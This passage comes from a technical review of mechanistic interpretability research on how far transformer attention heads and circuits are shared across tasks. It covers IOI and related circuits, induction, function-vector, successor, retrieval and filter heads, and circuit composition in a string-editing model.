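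The contrast is even larger in IoU than in the published percentages. But if we look only at attention heads, the comparison tasks have more in common with IOI than those percentages imply. Four of the seven heads in the World Capitals circuit are mover heads that also appear in the other two circuits. They attend to "France" and promote "Paris", although "Paris" isn't in the prompt. Early MLP blocks have apparently added information about the country at the "France" position, and the mover heads move the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

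The overlap with Greater-Than is less interesting. Three of the shared heads are induction heads, which respond because the first two digits of the year occur twice. The numerical comparison happens mostly in the MLP blocks. So two tasks that the model solves differently can share the heads that find repetitions or move information, even though most of their circuits differ.

### Larger versions of GPT-2

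The same study provides the clearest evidence against generalizing the 78% figure to other models. Merullo and colleagues repeated the first stage of path patching in GPT-2 Large (720 heads) and GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads), and listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. IOI and Colored Objects shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

The two tasks overlapped more in the functions of their important heads than in the heads themselves. All five shared heads in GPT-2 Large were mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, five of the top ten heads for indirect object identification played the same role in Colored Objects, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover, but other heads had larger effects on Colored Objects. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more possible paths to the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly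 the same heads.

A top-ten list is also a very strict test in a model with 1,200 heads, since a head that ranks third for one task and eleventh for the other doesn't count as shared. And the comparison covers only heads that affect the logits directly, so the tasks might still share heads that detect repetition earlier in the model. The two circuits in GPT-2 XL may therefore still overlap, and the result shows only that the count of shared heads can fall to zero between two tasks that a model solves in much the same way.

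### Continuing a sequence

IOI and Colored Objects look different but require a similar procedure. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more obviously related tasks: continuing a sequence of numerals (1, 2, 3), number words (one, two, three) or months (January, February, March). They gave GPT-2 small each sequence inside short statements about people or objects, such as the months in which several people were born. They removed components one at a time and kept those whose removal reduced performance to below 80% of the full model's.

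Four attention heads were important in all three circuits. Removing any one of them lowered performance by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task. Lan and colleagues worked out a likely role for each. Head 4.4 connects neighboring members of a sequence, but only when they are in order. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the end of the prompt. Head 9.1 attends to the latest member and promotes the one after it.

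The fourth head, 0.1, is one of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit. It probably responds to the wording that repeats from one statement to the next, and Lan and colleagues don't consider it specific to sequences. They used the same sentences for all three tasks and changed only the numbers or months, so some of the overlap could come from the shared wording.

Head 9.1 is shared between tasks, but it doesn't do all the computation in every task. Given a numeral, it promotes the next one 87% of the time, compared with about 3% for an average head. Given a month, it doesn't promote the next month; for "August", its highest-scoring outputs are "eighth" and "ninth", or pieces of those words. It seems to treat the month as a position in an order, so another part of the model must supply the next month's name. Lan and colleagues think MLP block 9 does most of the computation that finds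 the next member of a sequence, because the right answer usually appears only after that block. Removing the block reduced performance by more than 90%.

Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks and included the IOI circuit for comparison. Each score below is the circuit's logit difference between the correct next item and the last item in the prompt, as a percentage of the full model's.

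| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The number-word circuit does well on all three tasks. It contains all but one of the heads in the numeral circuit, plus some others, so the number-word task seems to require the components used for numerals and more. The months circuit does much worse on numerals and number words than the circuits for those tasks do on months.

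The IOI circuit failed on all three, slightly favoring a repeat of the last item. Lan and colleagues had given it every MLP block in the model, including block 9, so it failed because it lacked the right attention heads. Of the four heads that the sequence circuits share, it has only 0.1, a general-purpose head.

They found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Its three sequence circuits each have roughly 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and 16 heads appear in all three. Zeroing the heads from any one circuit made the model fail on at least 96% of number sequences, including ones that count up in twos or hundreds, and on at least 92% of two-digit sums and subtractions. Zeroing 100 random heads made it fail on 3% to 28% of the sequences and 20% to 33% of the arithmetic.

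Lan and colleagues conclude that counting and arithmetic share circuits. But they never drew their random sets of heads from the 16 that all three circuits share, and the model may need some of those 16 for almost any prompt. The tests all involved numbers or ordered lists, so they can't show whether it does. A smaller intervention gives more specific evidence, although the effect is weaker. Zeroing just the three most important shared heads made the model fail on 37% of questions about what month it will be after a given number of months, while zeroing three random heads made it fail on 13%.

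### The same task with harder prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examines how much the circuit changes within a single task, using IOI prompts on which the procedure Wang and colleagues described should fail. In "Matthew and Robert had fun. Matthew was happy. Robert gave a ring to", both names occur twice, so a rule that discards repeated names leaves no answer. A harder version mentions the correct name three times.

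GPT-2 small still preferred the correct name about 89% of the time when both names occurred twice, although its average logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12. When the correct name occurred three times, the difference fell to 1.23. The isolated IOI circuit hardly got worse. Its logit difference was 2.72 on the first variant and 3.17 on the second, where it was more than twice the full model's.

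The circuit scored well because of a side effect of how researchers test circuits. They replace everything outside the circuit with average activations, and the original circuit has only one route into its duplicate-token heads, from the second mention of the giver. In the new prompts, the test therefore removed the information that "Matthew" was also repeated, which was what made the problem hard. The circuit detected only the repetition of "Robert", suppressed that name, and gave the right answer. In the full model, one of the inhibition heads divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

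Nainani and colleagues then traced a new circuit for each variant. Both circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original and differed only in having extra edges, 10 for the first variant and 20 for the second, which let the heads detect the repetitions of the correct name. The new circuits include all 110 of the original's edges, so the edge IoU is 110/120, or 0.92, for the first variant and 110/130, or 0.85, for the second. The extra edges make the circuits worse at the task but more like the full model, and the new circuits recover 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference.

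They searched for these circuits starting from the original circuit, which favors overlap, but path patching didn't reveal any other heads with a substantial effect. Small changes to the prompt can therefore leave the set of heads intact. Other changes may alter it, since *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits traced for single IOI prompts cluster by prompt format.

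### Newer models

Most of these results come from versions of GPT-2. The 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues included IOI, Colored Objects, Greater-Than and a capital-city task in five newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the largest range their methods could handle: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. IOI, Colored Objects and a third task, in which the model tracks which box holds which object, had an average IoU of 0.27. That is well above the median of 0.11 for all pairs of tasks, but far below 0.78.

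Several differences besides the models could explain the gap. Hanna and colleagues counted edges instead of heads, including edges to and from MLP blocks. They also sized each circuit by its faithfulness instead of using a fixed 2% cut-off.

The two studies also contrasted prompts differently. Merullo and colleagues changed only which object the question asked about, so all the possible answers stayed in the prompt. Hanna and colleagues also changed the colors, and measured whether the model preferred the right color to one from the other prompt. A circuit could pass that test by promoting every color in its prompt, without identifying which object the question was about. Such a circuit would depend less on the heads that select between candidates, which are central to the comparison in GPT-2 Medium. Hanna and colleagues warn against comparing their circuits directly with those from older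 models. Their results support the idea that IOI and Colored Objects are unusually similar, but they don't establish how many attention heads the two tasks share in newer models.

In GPT-2, each attention head has its own keys, which determine what it can find at each position, and its own values, which determine what it copies from there. Many newer models instead use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 models, which use this design, with Pythia models, which don't. It measured how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible drop in task performance.

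For IOI, one head was enough in all three Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, while Pythia needed two to five. The difference was much larger for recalling facts that every model in the same family knew. Qwen2.5 again needed only one head, while Pythia needed 50 to 135. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, since disrupting one set of keys and values affects every head that uses it. But the two families also differ in training data and methods, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only comparing otherwise identical models could isolate the cause.

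In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the top head for IOI and the top head for factual recall were both in layer 0, the first layer. This doesn't show that the tasks share a head, because the results give only the layer of the top head for IOI. Even a shared head could be essential to both tasks without working like a mover or inhibition head, because the first layer feeds everything that follows. Removing all of that layer's attention heads lowered accuracy on factual recall by 97% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93% in the 7-billion-parameter one. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle layers, which did no harm, but this doesn't show whether the first-layer heads are specific to these tasks.

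## Which attention heads serve many tasks, and do they do the same job in each?

Merullo and colleagues began with two tasks and looked for heads that both use. Most of what is known about general-purpose heads comes from the opposite approach, in which researchers describe a job that a single head could do, score every head in a model on how well it fits, and then find out which tasks suffer without the highest-scoring heads.

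### Induction heads

Researchers first did this for induction heads, which continue repeated passages. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined them by a test in which the model reads a string of random tokens twice. On the second pass, an induction head has to attend to the token that came next the first time and raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use what it learned in training to predict what follows, so a head can pass only by using the context.

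"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which it defined as a model predicting text better when it has more preceding text to use. It measured this as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement came from induction heads. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. For example, induction heads form at the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improves.

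Olsson and colleagues also found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the test and performed more abstract tasks. One helped with translation between English, French and German. It attended to the word whose translation should come next, even when word order differed between the languages. Another worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pairing, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the four pairings. Olsson and colleagues presented these heads as anecdotal examples, which don't show how common such versatility is.

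Later work suggests that it is fairly rare for the same head to copy both whole words and individual tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concept induction heads, which copy whole words, from token induction heads, which copy random tokens one at a time. A model may receive "waxwing" as three tokens ("w", "ax" and "wing"). If a head's output just before the word also makes the second token more likely, the head is probably copying the whole word. In four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, few heads scored near the top on both measures, and the two scores were not correlated.

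The two groups also matter for different tasks. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a list of ten words and had it produce a second list. Ablating the concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but not on verbatim copying. Ablating the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. Neither ablation made the model worse at copying English words, which it can do by either route. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results for ablating token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

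A few heads still seem to copy both tokens and whole words. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B ranks third for copying tokens but also attends to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that heads like this copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. Ordinary induction heads also vary. Kissane and colleagues found that some in GPT-2 small respond mainly after a long stretch of repeated text and others after a short one.

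### Function-vector heads

In a narrower sense, in-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model should continue with "small". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a small set of heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" looked for heads that serve many tasks. For each task, it recorded every head's average output at the end of prompts with correct examples. It then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. A head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over many tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the paper took the ten highest-scoring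 heads out of 448 and added up their average outputs for each task, calling the sum a function vector.

Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples often makes the model do the task. Across six tasks, including antonyms, French translation and past tenses, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, the largest model. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given proper examples.

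The selection procedure favors heads that help on average, so some heads in the set may not matter for every task. But the vectors for all these tasks came from the same few heads, whose output differed in content from task to task.

Induction heads and function-vector heads had both been proposed to explain in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the top 2% of heads of each type in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. Zero overlap means little in the smallest model, where the top 2% of 48 heads is a single head. The two scores are also related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector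 score.

Earlier studies had drawn the wrong conclusion because of this correlation. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks taught by example fell more than when they ablated random heads. They then repeated the ablation but spared any head that was also among the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot, and the difference grew with model size.

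Which heads matter most depends on how in-context learning is defined, and Olsson and colleagues' claim holds up better for the kind they measured, the gap in prediction error between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models.

Research on larger models also suggests that heads selected this way are important. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on abstract patterns such as ABABCDC, where the next item is D. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest function-vector scores left accuracy about 43 percentage points lower than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 of 5,120 heads reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected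 from guessing. Because the heads were scored on the same kind of puzzle used for the test, this result shows that the method finds important heads in large models, but not that those heads also serve other tasks.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates heads that identify what kind of answer the task calls for from heads that work out the answer to the current question. The first group attends more to the answers in the examples, and the second attends more to the question. The top induction heads tend to rank high in the first group, which is another reason ablating them can disrupt tasks taught by example.

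*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies heads whose output, when converted into words, names the task. When the model is asked for the capital of Japan, the output of such a head might correspond to "capital city", and that of a different group of heads to "Tokyo". The study proposes that the first group's output determines what the second group looks up. It looks for heads that name the task across prompt styles, with or without examples, which is a stricter requirement than helping with one format.

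### Successor heads and copy suppression

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". Gould and colleagues test a head's weights instead of its behavior on prompts. They take a token's vector after the first MLP block, calculate what the head would output if it attended only to that token, and check which tokens that output favors. The head passes the test on "Monday" if its output favors "Tuesday" over every other day. A successor head is one that passes on more than half the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months, days and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small, which Lan and colleagues found in all three of their sequence circuits, does much the same with numerals.

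One head can do the same job for months as for numbers, moving each item one step along its sequence, because the model represents members of different sequences in a similar way. In Pythia-1.4B, the vector for "February" is roughly the sum of one part that means "second in its sequence" and another that means "month". Gould and colleagues tested this by combining the position part of the Roman numeral III with the "month" part of "January", which gave "March". They also found ten features that track the last digit of a position, so that "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share one. Replacing one of these features with another often changed which successor the head favored, though this failed for days and letters.

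The same head also helps with tasks other than finding successors. Gould and colleagues ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages from its training data and looked for places where its successor head improved the prediction. Successors accounted for 38.2% of the improvement. Acronyms, copying and predicting a later member of a sequence made up about a third, and the rest fitted none of these categories. Predicting later members may be a side effect of finding successors, since the head's weights favor all later members over earlier ones. Acronyms are harder to explain that way. When the text introduces an abbreviation that ends in D, the head attends to "Defense" and promotes the abbreviation, which has no obvious connection to counting.

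The best example of a head with one main job is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, studied in *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023). When earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appeared in the context, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 makes "love" less likely, which leaves more probability for "war".

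McDougall and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text by removing everything the head does except attending to tokens that the model already predicts and lowering their logits. The stripped-down head kept 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's predictions.

Head 10.7 is also one of the two negative mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in the IOI circuit. In IOI, the mover heads predict the correct answer, "Matthew", but head 10.7 suppresses it because it has already occurred in the prompt. This suppression improves predictions on ordinary text but looks like a mistake in the IOI circuit. It also complicates ablation, because removing the mover heads leaves the negative heads less to suppress, which explains 39% of the model's ability to compensate for the removal. The head does the same thing in both settings, but researchers who studied only IOI would give it a different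 role from those who studied only ordinary text. This level of detail exists for one head in a small 2019 model, however, and almost a quarter of the head's effect remains unexplained.

### Retrieval and filter heads

Long documents call for a different kind of copying. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies:

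retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence copied by the head ÷ tokens in the hidden sentence.

A head counts as copying a token if it attends most to that token just as the model outputs it. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the cut-off for a retrieval head. The scores for a model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those for its later versions, such as one trained for chat or for longer texts. Further training therefore seems to reuse the existing heads instead of producing new ones.

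Masking about 50 of these heads brought every tested model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less harm. The same heads also mattered for answering questions about news articles. In Mistral-7B, masking them impaired step-by-step reasoning, in which the model has to keep returning to the question and its own earlier steps, but made little difference when the model gave only a final answer. This is useful evidence of generality because the tasks look quite different but all require fetching something from the text.

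Some retrieval heads are more general than others. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 were active whatever the hidden sentence was about. Weaker ones responded only to certain phrases, for example to "eating a sandwich" but not to the name of the park in the same sentence. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest heads, the model often recovered only part of the sentence.

The idea of retrieval heads has held up well enough to be useful in practice. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models on the contrast between their normal output and their output with the retrieval heads masked. This improved performance on long texts in four models, especially those where a few heads did most of the retrieval. The definition has changed, though. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving long-text performance without training, selects heads by how much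 they attend from a question to the relevant part of a realistic document, so a head can qualify without copying anything word for word.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that select list items by meaning. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model is asked to find the fruit in a list, certain heads in its middle layers attend to the fruit, and the same heads attend to the vehicle when the model is asked for that instead. Sen Sharma and colleagues took these heads' query vectors, which specify what kind of item to attend to, from a prompt about fruit and inserted them into a prompt about vehicles with a different list. The model then picked the fruit from the new list 86% of the time.

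They had located these heads using only categories of objects, but the swap also worked 84% of the time for people's professions, 58% for the countries of landmarks, and 50% for nationalities. It worked only 4% of the time for rhymes, so the heads seem to select items by meaning but not by sound. The swap also worked across languages and list formats, but poorly when the question came before the list. The model can then mark each item as a match while reading it, and has less need to search at the end.

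### Heads that nearly every prompt needs

A head can appear in many circuits simply because removing it disrupts the model's output on any task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "universal heads" in several Llama and Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Removing them hurts performance on every kind of task and often makes the models produce repetitive or garbled text, so these heads would count as shared between almost any two tasks. One of them, in Llama 3.1 8B, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, so it may help later heads direct their attention to that marker when no other token is relevant to them.

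At the other extreme, a head can show a clear and consistent pattern of attention without mattering much, so the pattern alone is not enough to establish that the head has a job. Pinier and colleagues found heads in all 17 models that attend to whichever item stands out, such as the B in AAABAAA. Removing heads in order of how well they fit this pattern mostly did less damage than removing random heads. To see whether these heads were useful elsewhere, they tested Llama-3.1-70B on eight other tasks, and on seven of them removing the heads again did less damage than removing random heads typically did.

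Many heads probably fall between these extremes. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies several heads that help models translate correctly across different language pairs and grammatical problems. Some of these heads attend to different kinds of words in each case. The study suggests that their outputs share something that helps in all of these cases, but it doesn't identify what.

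### The same facts under two instructions

Comparisons between tasks usually change the text as well as the task, so a head might behave differently just because the words differ. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, avoided this by keeping the facts in the prompt the same and changing only the instruction. Each prompt states whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C and from A to C, with made-up words as the names. The model is asked either whether the first two arrows form a path from A to C through B, or whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. The correct answers differ when, for example, the path exists but the direct arrow doesn't.

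They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Falcon-H1. In each, they chose three attention heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3) and one later point in the residual stream. They then measured two things. Influence is how strongly a head affects a later point in the model. They shifted the head's output in both directions along the line that separates the two instructions, and calculated

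influence = (response to the positive shift − response to the negative shift) ÷ distance between the shifts.

Importance is how far the right answer's lead over the wrong one falls when an average replaces the head's whole output.

Changing the instruction changed the influences in all five models. In the smaller Falcon model, asking about the direct arrow instead of the path raised H1's influence on H3 from 0.011 to 0.024, and its influence on H2 from −0.0145 to slightly above zero.

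In the other four models, Mohapatra and Bassett treated the pattern of influences and the pattern of importance as vectors and measured how far each one rotated between the two tasks. The influence vector rotated further in every model, by an extra 30° in Gemma, 14° in Llama, 12° in Qwen and 0.8° in Falcon.

This may not show that heads change how they affect each other more than they change in importance, because the importance vectors also include the residual stream. Replacing the residual stream has a far larger effect than replacing any of the heads, so it accounts for at least 97.8% of the squared length of each importance vector and largely stops the vector from turning. When Mohapatra and Bassett compared only the three heads, the difference between the two angles was not clearly above or below zero in any of the four models. In Gemma, the influences among the heads turned by only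 about 0.5°.

Their next experiments give stronger evidence. In Gemma and Qwen, they altered the activations for a single fact so that, for example, an absent arrow registered as present. When the instruction made that fact relevant, this moved the answer further than when it didn't, by 13 to 17 logits in Gemma and 36 to 52 in Qwen, depending on the fact.

Mohapatra and Bassett then changed the task without changing the text it applied to. They used two simpler instructions, one to answer whether fact 1 was present and the other to answer whether fact 2 was. They calculated the average difference between the activations for the two instructions just before layer 12, and added it to the model's activations while it processed a prompt about fact 1. Both models switched to the answer for fact 2. Across edits in both directions, the answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed.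 Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

The heads switched as well. The table shows the mean squared change in the outputs of H2 and H3 when a fact went from absent to present. The written instruction was about fact 1 throughout.

| Model | Head | Fact 1, before edit | Fact 1, after edit | Fact 2, before edit | Fact 2, after edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | H2 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
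| Gemma | H3 | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen | H2 | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen | H3 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

After the edit, each head responded to fact 2 about as strongly as it had to fact 1. Most other heads in the later layers shifted in the same direction. But no single head controlled the answer. Restoring H2 or H3 to its original output with the edit still in place undid only 0.6% to 1.6% of the change in the answer's logits.

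The edit also changed how H3 responds to changes in H2. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett built two linear maps to predict this response, one with the edit and one without it. In a separate test, they changed a fact at H2 and tried to predict the effect on H3. In Gemma, the map for the model's current state had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two maps. In Qwen, the reduction was only 5.0%.

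The gap exists partly because linear maps work poorly in Qwen. Even the right map had only 19% less error than predicting no change in H3, compared with 82% less in Gemma. Each map also came from measurements on the same prompt it was tested on, so the result shows that the relation between the two heads depends on the task but doesn't provide a way to predict that relation on new prompts.

A final experiment used versions of Gemma and Qwen with extra training on graph questions. The questions were about whether two arrows were both present, so one arrow could affect the answer only if the other was there. When an arrow could affect the answer, the same change to H2 produced a squared response in H3 that was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it could not. But after adjusting for random changes of the same size, Gemma showed this effect for only one of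 the two arrows.

### One operation or several?

Results like these could mean that a shared head performs one fixed operation on whatever the task supplies, or that it can perform several operations and uses different ones in different tasks. In a narrow sense the first reading is always right, because a head's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. But that reading is informative only if one short description can predict what the head does in every task.

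Mohapatra and Bassett's heads fit the first reading quite well, because "Respond to the fact that the instruction asks about" describes their behavior both before and after the edit. H2 could affect H3 differently after the edit without performing a second operation, because the edit also changed the input H3 receives from the rest of the model. But the table shows only how strongly the heads responded. Two responses of the same size could contain different information, so the experiment doesn't rule out the second reading.

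Filter heads are a clearer example of heads that perform one operation across tasks, since inserting a new query is enough to make them search for something else. Similarly, one of the three heads that Li and Subramani found in all six of their circuits for Llama-3.2-3B gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI. Olsson and colleagues give two possible explanations for heads that both copy and translate, and each involves a single operation. The heads might follow a general rule of which literal copying is a special case, or they might always copy, but from inputs in which earlier layers have given a word and its translation similar representations.

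The successor head that also completes acronyms is better evidence that one head can perform several operations. So is the estimate by Kissane and colleagues that most heads in GPT-2 small each have several unrelated roles, although this estimate depends on how broadly one defines a role. In a two-layer model, they found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction", which someone who didn't know about induction might mistake for hundreds of separate jobs.

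The two readings also apply to heads that change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads start with high induction scores that later decline. Yin and Steinhardt think these heads probably switch from induction, the simpler job, to the more useful function-vector job. The heads might instead keep doing induction and add other jobs, so that induction takes up a smaller share of their attention. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But that evidence covers only heads with low induction scores, so heads that score on both measures could still be doing both jobs.

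Ablating a whole head cannot show whether it does the same job in each task. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation disrupts all of a head's functions at once, so it can show that the head is important but not what it does. Researchers can also misjudge a head's importance. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that they can ablate the wrong quantity by intervening at the wrong point in the head's calculation. It also finds that an effect that seems specific to one task may not recur in a new test. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes naming heads after the task that revealed them, since separate labels can hide how the heads are related.

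One more informative experiment would keep only the proposed operation and delete the rest of the head, as McDougall and colleagues did, but report the result for each task separately. Most of the head's effect should survive on every task if it has a single operation, but vanish on some tasks if it has several. An overall figure such as 76.9% could come from either pattern.

Another test of whether a head does the same job in two tasks is to move part of its input from one task to the other, as with the queries of filter heads. If the head performs the same operation in both, it should apply that operation to the new material. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the model may have computed the answer another way, as it does when the question comes before the list.

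The most direct test would be to remove the last-digit features from the input to the successor head in Pythia-1.4B and measure the head's contribution to both sequences and acronyms. If the head stopped finding successors but still helped complete acronyms, the two behaviors would depend on separate information within the same head. If both failed, and removing random features of the same size harmed neither, the behaviors would have more in common than they appear to.

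## Are circuits for compound tasks built from the circuits of their parts?

Some tasks consist of smaller ones. To find the Spanish word for the opposite of "bogus", a person might first think of the opposite, "authentic", and then translate it as "auténtico". If a language model does the same, researchers who have found its circuits for antonyms and translation should know most of the circuit for the combined task.

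If g is the first step and f the second, the combined task is f(g(x)), and the hypothesis is that

circuit for f(g(x)) ≈ (circuit for f) ∪ (circuit for g).

The union (∪) contains every unit that belongs to at least one of the two circuits. Under a weaker version, the compound circuit contains both smaller circuits but may also contain other units. It probably has some extra edges, because the components that compute f must receive the result of g, and neither task requires that connection by itself.

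The order of the layers gives reason to doubt even the weaker version. A transformer goes through its layers once for each token, so components can use the result of g only if they come after the ones that produce it. Suppose a model translates words in layers 5 to 10 but doesn't compute the antonym until layer 12. Its usual translation circuit comes too early to translate the antonym. The model would need another way to translate in the later layers, or a route to "auténtico" that doesn't go through "authentic". It could also write out "authentic" first, which would then pass through all the layers.

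### Combining circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, combined circuits in a small transformer that edits strings of symbols. They trained it from scratch on PCFG SET, an artificial dataset with ten operations and many combinations of them. Six of the operations take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
| --- | --- |
| Copy | A B C D |
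| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four take two strings and either join them or discard one. The model has about 58 million parameters and answers 83% to 100% of prompts correctly, depending on the operation.

To find a circuit, Mondorf and colleagues froze the model and trained a mask, which is a set of on/off switches, one for each number in the output of every attention or MLP block. (They call these numbers neurons, although they are not the neurons inside an MLP block.) The training minimizes

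difference from the full model's output + λ × number of neurons left on,

where a larger λ produces a smaller circuit. Neurons that are off take their average value over prompts for the same operation. As a check, the researchers built several tiny transformers from explicit programs, and the method recovered the known circuits.

In the main model, the smallest circuit, for copy, contains 13% of the neurons, and the largest, for joining two strings in reverse order, contains 39%. Most pairs of circuits have an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift, which all rearrange a string, overlap more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42. Random circuits the same size as these three would have an IoU of about 0.09.

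However, the overlap is a poor guide to what each circuit can do. Mondorf and colleagues describe the copy circuit as largely embedded in the others, but each contains only 42% to 57% of it. The reverse circuit contains 57% of the copy circuit but never copies a string correctly, while the repeat circuit contains 42% and copies correctly 90% of the time.

They then tested unions of circuits on all six single-string operations. The table shows how often the repeat circuit, the reverse circuit and their union gave exactly the right answer.

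| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Union | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

On the echo task, neither circuit can reliably turn A B C D into A B C D D, but their union usually can. Other unions also gained abilities. The union of the swap and repeat circuits reversed 56% of strings correctly, compared with 27% for swap alone and 12% for repeat alone.

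But unions also lost abilities. The union of repeat and reverse contains every neuron in the reverse circuit, yet its accuracy on reverse fell from 96% to 10%. The union of swap and repeat could no longer repeat a string at all. This may be partly because Mondorf and colleagues set the neurons outside each union to their average values on the first circuit's task. The union of repeat and reverse therefore behaves differently from the union of reverse and repeat, even though both contain the same neurons.

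The model learned only these operations, which limits what the results can show about language models. All its neurons were available for editing strings, and its training data included many combinations of operations, which may favor reusable parts. A language model has to learn such tasks alongside everything else and may rarely see some of them.

The unions don't test the hypothesis directly, even in this model. The model had learned combinations such as reversing a string and then repeating it, but Mondorf and colleagues looked only for the circuits of single operations, so they had no compound circuit to compare with a union.

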